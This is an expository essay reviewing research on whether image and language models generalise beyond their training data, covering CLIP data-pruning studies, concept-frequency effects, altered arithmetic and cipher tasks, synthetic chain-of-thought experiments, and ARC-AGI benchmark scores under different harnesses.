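A classifier trained on 400 million pictures from the web usually copes better with sketches and odd viewpoints than one trained on a million photographs. The classifier may have learned more general rules from the larger collection, such as recognising a dog by its outline instead of its fur, or the collection may contain so many sketches and odd viewpoints that few of the test pictures are really new. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) gives the second kind of explanation, describing the prevailing strategy of enlarging datasets as one that leaves a model with less generalising to do because it is less likely to meet something it hasn't seen.

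Both explanations predict that accuracy on unusual pictures rises with the amount of data, so a rising curve does not favour either. They make different predictions about a network retrained without the familiar examples. Its accuracy should fall only a little if it learns general rules, but should drop towards that of a network trained on the small collection if it relies on familiarity. However, "familiar examples" could mean near copies of the test picture, sketches of the same animal, or sketches of any kind, and the results depend on which the experimenter removes.

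### CLIP

The main test case is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption would get similar lists and mismatched pairs would not. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the category whose caption has the list most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user provides no labelled examples of the categories.

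One version of CLIP scored 63% on ImageNet's ordinary test photographs and 42% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same thousand categories. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network trained on ImageNet that scores 68% on the photographs would typically score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's effective robustness, its accuracy above that level, was therefore nearly 30 points.

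In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution. They ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions as labels and the training objective. Replacing ImageNet with YFCC, a collection of Flickr pictures, substantially changed how robust the trained models were. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) attributes to them the view that image diversity is the main source of robustness. This fits both generalisation and familiarity, since a diverse collection might force a network to learn general rules or might include the test conditions.

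### Removing the closest pictures

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures that outside researchers had used to reproduce CLIP. LAION contained near copies of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training photographs. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches with duplicates in the data, but only 35% of those without a similar image there. That points towards familiarity, although sketches that people copy around the web may also be clearer than average.

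To find out how much the similar pictures mattered, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION pictures and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet photograph was. Deleting these 8.3 million pictures left training data no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. In the same experiment with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, removing 5.7 million pictures lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

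If the closest pictures fully explained CLIP's advantage on the sketches, removing them should have cut accuracy by 36 points, to about 14%. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points, about 15% of that advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that some other property of the data must drive most of CLIP's performance.

They also saw a limitation in the test. The procedure deleted dog sketches that resembled those in the test set, but it left many sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP might have learned what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from drawings of cats, and so generalised only to a new combination of the two.

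### Removing the drawings

A second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed drawings of every kind. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases. A picture counted as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They used classifiers trained on these labels to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION. Using the classifiers, they also found that the first study's pruned data still contained around 11 million renditions.

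The researchers then trained CLIP models on different collections of 57 million pictures. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained photographs among the supposed drawings. The average accuracies were:

| Training pictures (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
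| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as drawings, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. Its effective robustness on renditions also fell to a level similar to that of ImageNet-trained models, so most of CLIP's advantage on this kind of shift came from having renditions in its training data.

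The remaining 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance, which is below 1%. Part of it may come from stray renditions, since in checks 2% to 5% of the pictures that the classifier accepted as natural were something else, which would be one to three million of the 57 million. But the study also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer added drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings, so a network does learn something useful about drawings from photographs.

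On most of the rendition tests, models trained without renditions reached about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples. This ratio changed little between collections of 4 million and 57 million pictures, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger collections too. That is reasonable, but commercial models train on far more pictures, and the ratio might change over the next two orders of magnitude even though it was stable over this one.

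The model trained on natural images kept its effective robustness to other shifts between photographs, such as objects in unusual positions. This may be real generalisation, or the 57 million photographs may already include enough objects in unusual positions. Filtering out such photographs would be harder than removing drawings, because there is no clear point at which a chair's position becomes unusual.

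Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP on data in which they controlled both the styles and the objects, then tested it on new combinations. The models needed a diverse mixture of training styles to generalise, both to a completely new style and to new objects in a partly familiar one. Surprisingly, they sometimes did worse on the partly familiar style than on the completely new one, if the training data included an unsuitable selection of objects in that style. One possible reason is that a network which has seen sketches only of cats and horses learns to treat the sketch style as a sign of a cat or a horse.

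### Ten times the examples for the same gain

The pruning studies concern unfamiliar styles, but a picture can also be unfamiliar because it shows something rare. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five collections of training pictures. They counted a picture only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging program detected it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP.

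Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples:

```
accuracy ≈ a + b · log10(number of examples)
```

The constant b is the gain from having ten times as many examples. The figures for one CLIP architecture, trained on three collections, give a sense of its size:

| Training collection | No examples found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
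| CC-3M (3 million pictures) | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

For CC-12M, b is about 10 percentage points. Going from 50 examples of a concept to 500 therefore gives about the same gain as going from 500 to 5,000, although the second step takes ten times as many new pictures. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that such models learn concepts very inefficiently and that their results should not be called "zero-shot".

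Frequent concepts might also be easier to recognise, in which case the number of examples would not be the cause. Two checks make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Removing the 50 million pictures most similar to the test sets lowered accuracy substantially, but the relation between frequency and accuracy persisted. The relation also held for models trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions, in which concepts appeared at different frequencies than on the web.

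Each row of the table supports the familiarity explanation, but the columns give some support to generalisation. With one to ten examples of a concept, the model trained on 3 million pictures was right 12% of the time, compared with 52% for the one trained on 400 million. The additional pictures showed other things, but they seem to have helped. Accuracy was 52% even for concepts with no examples. Perhaps a model that has learned about many birds, and about the words people use to describe them, can match a new bird to its name.

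The columns are not directly comparable, because the concepts that are still rare among 400 million pictures are not the same ones that are rare among 3 million. The counts are also unreliable near zero because they miss any picture whose caption doesn't name the concept, so Udandarao and colleagues left the zero-count concepts out of their main analysis.

They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models scored 76% on ImageNet but only 45% on this test. A bigger model trained on a newer, carefully filtered collection scored 83% and 72%. So the gap can shrink a great deal, though this may simply be because the newer collection contains more examples of the rare concepts.

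Language models show a similar pattern in two studies cited by Udandarao and colleagues. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer factual questions better when the relevant facts occur often in their training text, and Razeghi and colleagues found that models do arithmetic better with numbers that occur often. The arithmetic result is stronger evidence against the idea that scale teaches general rules, because a model that had learned to add should add rare numbers as well as common ones. A fact such as a minor poet's birthplace can't be deduced, so a model that has seen it only once or not at all has nothing to generalise from.

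### Familiar parts in new combinations

Rare things can also be made of common parts. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found pictures of objects that never occurred together in CLIP's training data. They accurately predicted CLIP's performance on these pictures from how often each object occurred individually in that data. CLIP could handle new combinations, but its success still depended on how familiar the individual objects were.

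This ability matters even for a model trained on LAION-400M. Uselis and colleagues found that most noun-adjective pairs are rare or missing in that dataset, including plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, examined whether a network can learn to combine parts through scale itself. They built artificial tasks from a set of modules, each a table of weights. Adding up, for example, three of the sixteen tables gave the weights of a small network, whose outputs the learner had to reproduce. The learner was an ordinary network with no special structure for combining modules. It received an input and a description of the task, and the researchers tested it on combinations left out of training.

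With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the learner scored between 0.95 and 1.00 (where 1 is perfect prediction) on new combinations of up to three modules out of sixteen. It did so whether the task description was a sentence, a list of numbers or a few worked examples. The number of training tasks it needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

Larger networks can also memorise more, so it was not obvious that they would do better on new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues explain why they did by comparing the network size needed to memorise every task with the size needed to represent the general solution. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of sixteen and more than 900,000 ways to choose six out of thirty-two, so memorising every task soon requires a very large network. But they proved that a network can represent the general solution, to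 a given precision, with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof does not show that training will find such a network, though in these experiments it evidently did.

The success depended on conditions close to those in the theory of composition. Each module had to appear in training, and no group of modules could appear only in isolation from the rest. A few very common modules did no harm, but rare ones noticeably reduced accuracy on new combinations. The same problem with rare modules may explain part of the relation between frequency and accuracy in CLIP, if a network memorises the few examples of a rare thing instead of learning how it combines with others.

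More data of the same kind may not help at all. Uselis and colleagues trained networks on pictures with three values of each attribute, such as three shapes and three colours, with each value appearing in only one combination. With four times as many pictures of those combinations, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. This is a harsh test, because each shape always came in the same colour, so the network could not tell from the pictures which of the two a label referred to. But accuracy improved when the researchers added new combinations or more values and kept the dataset the same size.

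An experiment with robots supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to follow commands consisting of a verb, an adjective and a noun, training on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, they carried out 85% of the remaining commands. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, they carried out 29%. But the robots with the smaller vocabulary also trained on fewer commands (16 instead of 60), so the experiment does not separate the effect of more varied words from that of more practice.

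Enlarging the model without adding data can also fail to improve generalisation. *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles for studying composition, compared models with 1 million, 5 million and 25 million parameters on the same 100,000 training examples. The larger models did not do noticeably better on new combinations. This is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that size helps if there are enough data.

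Earlier results on language are mixed too. *-CFQ* (2020) tested models on translating questions into database queries. More training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but the task remained hard however much data was used. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes how Qiu and colleagues compared ways to adapt language models to a similar task. Larger models trained further on the task generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did do better when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

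### The kind of coverage that matters

Familiarity with drawings in general explains more than half of CLIP's success on them, while familiarity with particular pictures explains little. This partly supports the critics of deep learning. When a whole style is missing from the training data, a network can still do better than chance, but its accuracy falls a great deal. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, networks generally failed on tasks that contained a module absent from their training data.

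On the other hand, the training data did not have to cover the combinations, and there are vastly more combinations than parts. That weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument from the enormous number of possible conversations. They would have to show that new conversations keep introducing new parts or new ways of putting parts together, not just new arrangements of familiar parts. The experiments with artificial modules cannot settle this, because the researchers knew what the parts were, whereas nobody has a complete list of the parts of a conversation.

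The pruning studies were possible because anyone can download LAION. OpenAI never published the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP, so strictly speaking the results concern reproductions of the model.

Searching an open training set can show that it contains similar material, but not whether the model depended on it. To measure dependence, researchers have to remove the material and train the model again. The first pruning study found millions of pictures that closely resembled the test sketches, and CLIP kept most of its accuracy when trained without them. Retraining one of these small CLIP models took several days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Each such test on a frontier language model would cost about as much as training the original.

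## Do language models fail when familiar problems are altered?

Few outsiders could afford to retrain a frontier language model without selected parts of its data, but anyone can change a test question's names, numbers, length or conventions while keeping its logic. A model with a general method should do about as well on the altered question, while one that relies on remembered answers, or on remembered steps from similar problems, should do worse.

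In ordinary base ten, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine, where "10" stands for nine, the answer is 63. Adding 7 and 5 gives twelve, which is one nine and three units, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten, but a model's training text must contain far more sums in base ten than in base nine.

### Arithmetic in base nine

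Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the conventions of eleven kinds of task in this way. GPT-4 did best overall among the four models they tested. These are its results for addition when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Four-digit sums | 24.0% | 14.6% | 83.4% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
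| Two-digit sums after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had failed because it ignored the instruction to use another base. They asked it for the number after a given one, which also depends on the base. It was right 90% of the time in base nine, so it mostly understood the instruction, even though it got most of the sums wrong.

GPT-4 did better on two-digit sums in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. This suggests that familiarity helped. GPT-4 also did worse when other familiar tasks were altered. The programming language Python counts the items in a list from 0. When Wu and colleagues described an imaginary version that counts from 1, GPT-4's accuracy at working out what a program does fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. When they swapped the starting positions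 of the knights and bishops in chess, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4 usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, and models that were better at the ordinary version of a task were usually better at the altered one too, so Wu and colleagues did not conclude that the models only recite. The last row of the table also shows how much GPT-4 could learn from 16 examples in the prompt. Some of the remaining gap may come from difficulty, since sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average. People in a hurry might also make more mistakes in base nine. Wu and colleagues expect that people would manage with enough time, but they did not test this.

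### Common and rare ciphers

Ciphers allow a cleaner comparison. A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 2 turns "cat" into "ecv". Decoding takes the same steps for any shift. On the web, however, shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common than the others. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and 13 is a convention in online forums.

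In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They tested 100 sentences for each shift, and the prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty cannot explain the failure at 2, since GPT-4 succeeded at both 1 and 3. Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. With a shift of 12, for example, it decoded a sentence beginning "Well, it was not exactly planned" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Accuracy also depended on how probable the message was. With a common shift, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words.

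A year later the same team tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. GPT-4 had scored 76% at joining the first letters of a list of words but 3% at joining the second letters. The new model scored 100% and 99.9%.

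The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared when the tasks became harder. Although o1-preview could usually sort words into reverse alphabetical order without trouble, it did substantially worse at this than at ordinary sorting when every word began with the same letter. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote longer chains of thought for some rare tasks, even when nearly all its answers were correct. Familiarity thus still made tasks easier for o1-preview, but a model no longer needed a common shift to decode a cipher.

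### Five small kiwis

GSM8K is a collection of school word problems that language models had begun to solve very well. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the 50 sets of 100 questions to 25 models. Changing only the names had a small effect. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more, and adding conditions to a question lowered it further still.

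On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored in the upper part of their range on the altered sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, meaning that the models may have seen the original questions in training. But the average drop in accuracy from new names and numbers varied widely between models, and was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

They also treat the spread in scores across the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. One model's scores on its best and worst sets differed by about 15 percentage points. But some spread is inevitable when each set has only 100 questions. If a model had an independent 85% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores across 50 sets would typically differ by about 16 points. The spread therefore shows little more than that the models made mistakes.

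The best-known part of the study adds irrelevant remarks to maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks of this kind reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and even o1-preview's accuracy fell significantly. Several models did no better when shown eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers.

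Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. A model could then learn that every number in a word problem should be used, much as the pneumonia networks learned to recognise hospitals. This rule works for ordinary school problems but fails when a problem includes an irrelevant detail. Some pupils might make the same mistake because they expect a teacher to have a reason for mentioning that some kiwis are small. The result is good evidence that these models relied on the conventions of school word problems, but weaker evidence that they could not reason about quantities.

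All these results describe models from 2023 and 2024. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, says that current models still cannot count reliably, but its evidence comes mostly from that earlier period. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests whether models can trace the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the six recent models tested, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable mechanisms govern the consequences. The test's open-ended questions would be hard for people too, so low scores do not isolate the effect of an unfamiliar premise the way base-nine sums do.

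### Chain-of-thought reasoning trained from scratch

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the uncertainty about commercial training data by training their own models on an artificial language made of short strings of letters. The language has two main operations. F1 shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given a string and two operations, the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer. If the string is HUSP and both operations are F1, the model should write UHFC and then HUSP.

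An answer counted as an exact match only if the whole chain was correct:

| Difference between training and test | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| New pairing of two familiar operations | 0.01% |
| An operation missing from training | 0% |
| Strings of two, three, five or six letters after training on four | 0% |

The errors show that the models kept to the order of operations from training. A model that had seen only F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It produced the correct intermediate string, UHFC, but then wrote F2 as the next operation and moved the first letter to the end, giving HFCU. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of F1 and F2, every intermediate string was wrong, but every answer was right because the order makes no difference to the final string. A written chain of thought was therefore a poor guide to whether the model had followed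 the instructions.

Changes in length led to similar errors. A model trained on four-letter strings gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem. Models trained only on problems with two operations failed on problems with one or three. Zhao and colleagues also changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they did this more often, although some of these changes altered the problem itself, for example by deleting one of its two operations.

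Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with an upper bound on test error that rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it cannot show that a model will fail. A second theorem states that success becomes exponentially less likely as a problem gets more novel, but its proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1. The evidence that models fail therefore has to come from the experiments.

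### Do these small models stand for large ones?

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Tiny models trained on strings of letters may still reveal little about models trained on much of the internet, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their language lacks the richness of real text. They also fine-tuned two existing models, which means training them further on the new task. On new pairings of familiar operations, Llama3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%, so size alone, at least up to 14 billion parameters, did not solve the problem.

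The lack of variety in the training data is a more serious limitation. Two operations allow only four ordered pairs, and the models were trained on at most three of them. In experiments by Li and Webb, and by Redhardt and colleagues, variety in training strongly affected whether networks learned a general rule. A large model fine-tuned on three pairs of operations still has little variety in its training for the new task. When Zhao and colleagues grouped their training strings so that the lengths varied, their models also performed better on new lengths.

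The score of zero on an operation missing from training is even weaker evidence. A model that has never seen F2 or been told what it means cannot know what to do, and neither could a person. A fairer test of a large model would state the rule in words. McCoy and colleagues had already done this with a very similar task, since F1 is the cipher with a shift of 13. When told that the shift was 12, o1-preview decoded ordinary sentences about as well as it did with a shift of 13.

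The failure on new pairings is real, because the training data showed what each operation does. It shows that a model can learn to write correct chains of thought without learning to combine the steps. But the experiment does not establish that a model trained on much more varied data has the same weakness. Adding just 0.015% of examples of the missing kind was enough for the small models to learn it quickly. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch and warn against mistaking it for generalisation, but the quick learning suggests that the models already had most of what they needed.

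### The puzzle dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles that become harder as pieces are added. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

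A reply the same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the scoring had counted limits on a model's output as limits on its reasoning, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. (Its acknowledgements credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The Tower of Hanoi takes 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, or 32,767 moves for fifteen. Even at five tokens a move, listing them all would take more than 160,000 tokens. The reply also pointed out that a long solution need not be difficult. A program of a few lines can print every move, so the reply recommended accepting other forms of solution.

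A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly as discs are added, even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. A model that makes each move correctly with a probability of 99.9% would complete the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, 36% of the time, but the thirteen-disc puzzle, which takes 8,191 moves, only about 0.03% of the time. The Tower of Hanoi is also a textbook exercise with a well-known method, so failing at it is a failure on a familiar kind of problem.

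The objections do not affect the comparison on easier puzzles, where a long chain of thought sometimes helped and sometimes did not. Models also still have trouble carrying out simple procedures over many steps, even when the answer is short enough to write down. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), two models copied sequences exactly up to a few hundred items, then began to make errors. Among models that can answer with or without reasoning, reasoning did not raise the typical limit on counting identical items. However, three models could carry out some other tasks several times longer than their counting limit, because they could write down the current state after each step.

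This limit is much milder than the one Zhao and colleagues found, where a single extra letter was enough to cause failure. Still, a person with a pencil, or a short computer program, would not have this limit. It therefore supports Marcus's case for giving networks symbolic tools more than it supports a general claim that models cannot generalise beyond their training distribution.

### Imitation and trial and error

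How a model learns a task can affect whether it still performs well when the rules change. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the correct answers it is shown, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own successful attempts.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task with images. They trained models under one set of rules, then tested them under different rules and on images that looked different. Models trained by reinforcement learning applied what they had learned to the new rules and images, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning tended to memorise the training rules. But reinforcement learning worked only after some supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

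The contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is less absolute than their title suggests. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases. It proposes narrowing the remaining gap by selecting training examples better. If that works, part of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the examples each method uses. The comparison also affects how far the results of Zhao and colleagues extend, since their models learned by imitating correct chains, while o1-preview had also learned by reinforcement.

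### Does success on one altered test predict success on another?

A model that copes with one kind of change might fail on the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this with a task in which a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on a few examples from one collection of sentence pairs, then tested them on seven others. These are some of the results after training on 128 examples from the collection MNLI, where guessing gives 50%:

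| Test collection | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| SciTail | 74.7% | 53.7% |
| PAWS | 48.6% | 66.9% |

OPT and OLMo2 do about equally well on the dataset they were trained on. Someone who tested them only on SciTail would conclude that OPT generalises and OLMo2 hardly does, while results on PAWS alone would suggest the opposite.

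Boglioni and colleagues also calculated a measure much like effective robustness for each unfamiliar collection at each stage of a model's training. They then checked whether high values on one collection went with high values on another. They did for some pairs, but for others high values tended to go with low ones. The same pair could give opposite results for different models, and larger models were no more consistent.

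Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because the study used only three training runs for each setting and OPT's accuracy fluctuated a great deal during training. The study also covered only one task and no model above 32 billion parameters. Still, the inconsistency is a reason not to treat base-nine sums, ciphers or the kiwi problem as a measure of overall generalisation. A model that ignores the irrelevant detail about small kiwis may still fail at reverse sorting, and a model that fails at both may still apply a familiar method to new numbers.

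## Do frontier systems solve problems that are new?

An altered problem still has a lot in common with the original, so researchers also test models on unpublished problems and on unsolved ones. ARC is the best-known attempt to test models on unpublished problems, and open questions in mathematics provide the unsolved ones.

### A new rule for every puzzle

In the coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1, every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the puzzles that count towards the score out of public view. Solving them takes only core knowledge, such as a sense of what an object is, how to count, and the difference between inside and outside. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, with B for blue, Y for yellow and a dot for black:

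```
          input               output
Pair 1    B B B . B . B       B B B . B . B
          B . B . B . B       B Y B . B . B
          B B B . B B B       B B B . B B B

Pair 2    . B B B B . .       . B B B B . .
          . B . . B . .       . B Y Y B . .
          . B B B B . .       . B B B B . .

Test      B B B B . B B .     ?
          B . . B . B . .
          B B . B . B B .
          . B B B . . . .
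```

The simplest rule that fits the example pairs is to colour yellow whatever the blue cells completely enclose. Colouring every black cell that lies between two blue ones doesn't fit pair 1, where the inside of the open shape stays black. Colouring one cell per shape doesn't fit pair 2, which has two yellow cells. In the test grid, the left-hand shape encloses three cells, which turn yellow. The right-hand shape has a gap, so its inside stays black.

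According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. In 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version whose puzzles combine several rules. In the example above, the colour of the filling might depend on the number of enclosed cells, and the largest shape might then have to move into a corner. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95.0% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

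ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. In a game called tu93, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols, and has to work out what the controls do, how the guards behave and how to win by trying actions and seeing what changes. In the six games of the 2025 preview, each new level also added new rules (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). The preview's final evaluation allowed a program up to 96,000 actions in a single game, enough for extensive trial and error. In the full version, the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that searches blindly scores poorly.

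### Two scores for the same model

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the program that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, passes the model's action back, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

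ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between turns, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. Under the Standard harness, the model is like a player who forgets everything before each move except what is on a notepad. These are some of the results for different settings of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run:

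| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better using the adapter with no reasoning effort than using the Standard harness with maximum reasoning effort. It also criticises a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

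But the headline is overstated. Neither harness includes an explanation of how a game works. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record also helped Sol. Sol's score started low, though, so tripling it still left it far below 99.9%. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that many of its failures under the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

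With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for the people who completed the level. People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's run cost $18,817, which is more than about $125 a game, because the hidden set is only part of the roughly 150 games ARC Prize planned for the whole benchmark. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at electricity prices.

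### Practice on similar games

Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still prepare it for games of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that the earlier puzzles became vulnerable to this as developers expanded training data to target them. The public practice games show the format of the new test. A laboratory could write thousands of similar games and train a model on them automatically, since a program can check whether a game has been won. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this OpenAI did.

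Prior experience affects the comparison with people. ARC Prize's testers were about 500 members of the public, not selected for experience with puzzles. Somebody who had already played a thousand such games would probably also beat their median. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs within a game, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for the experience a system had beforehand.

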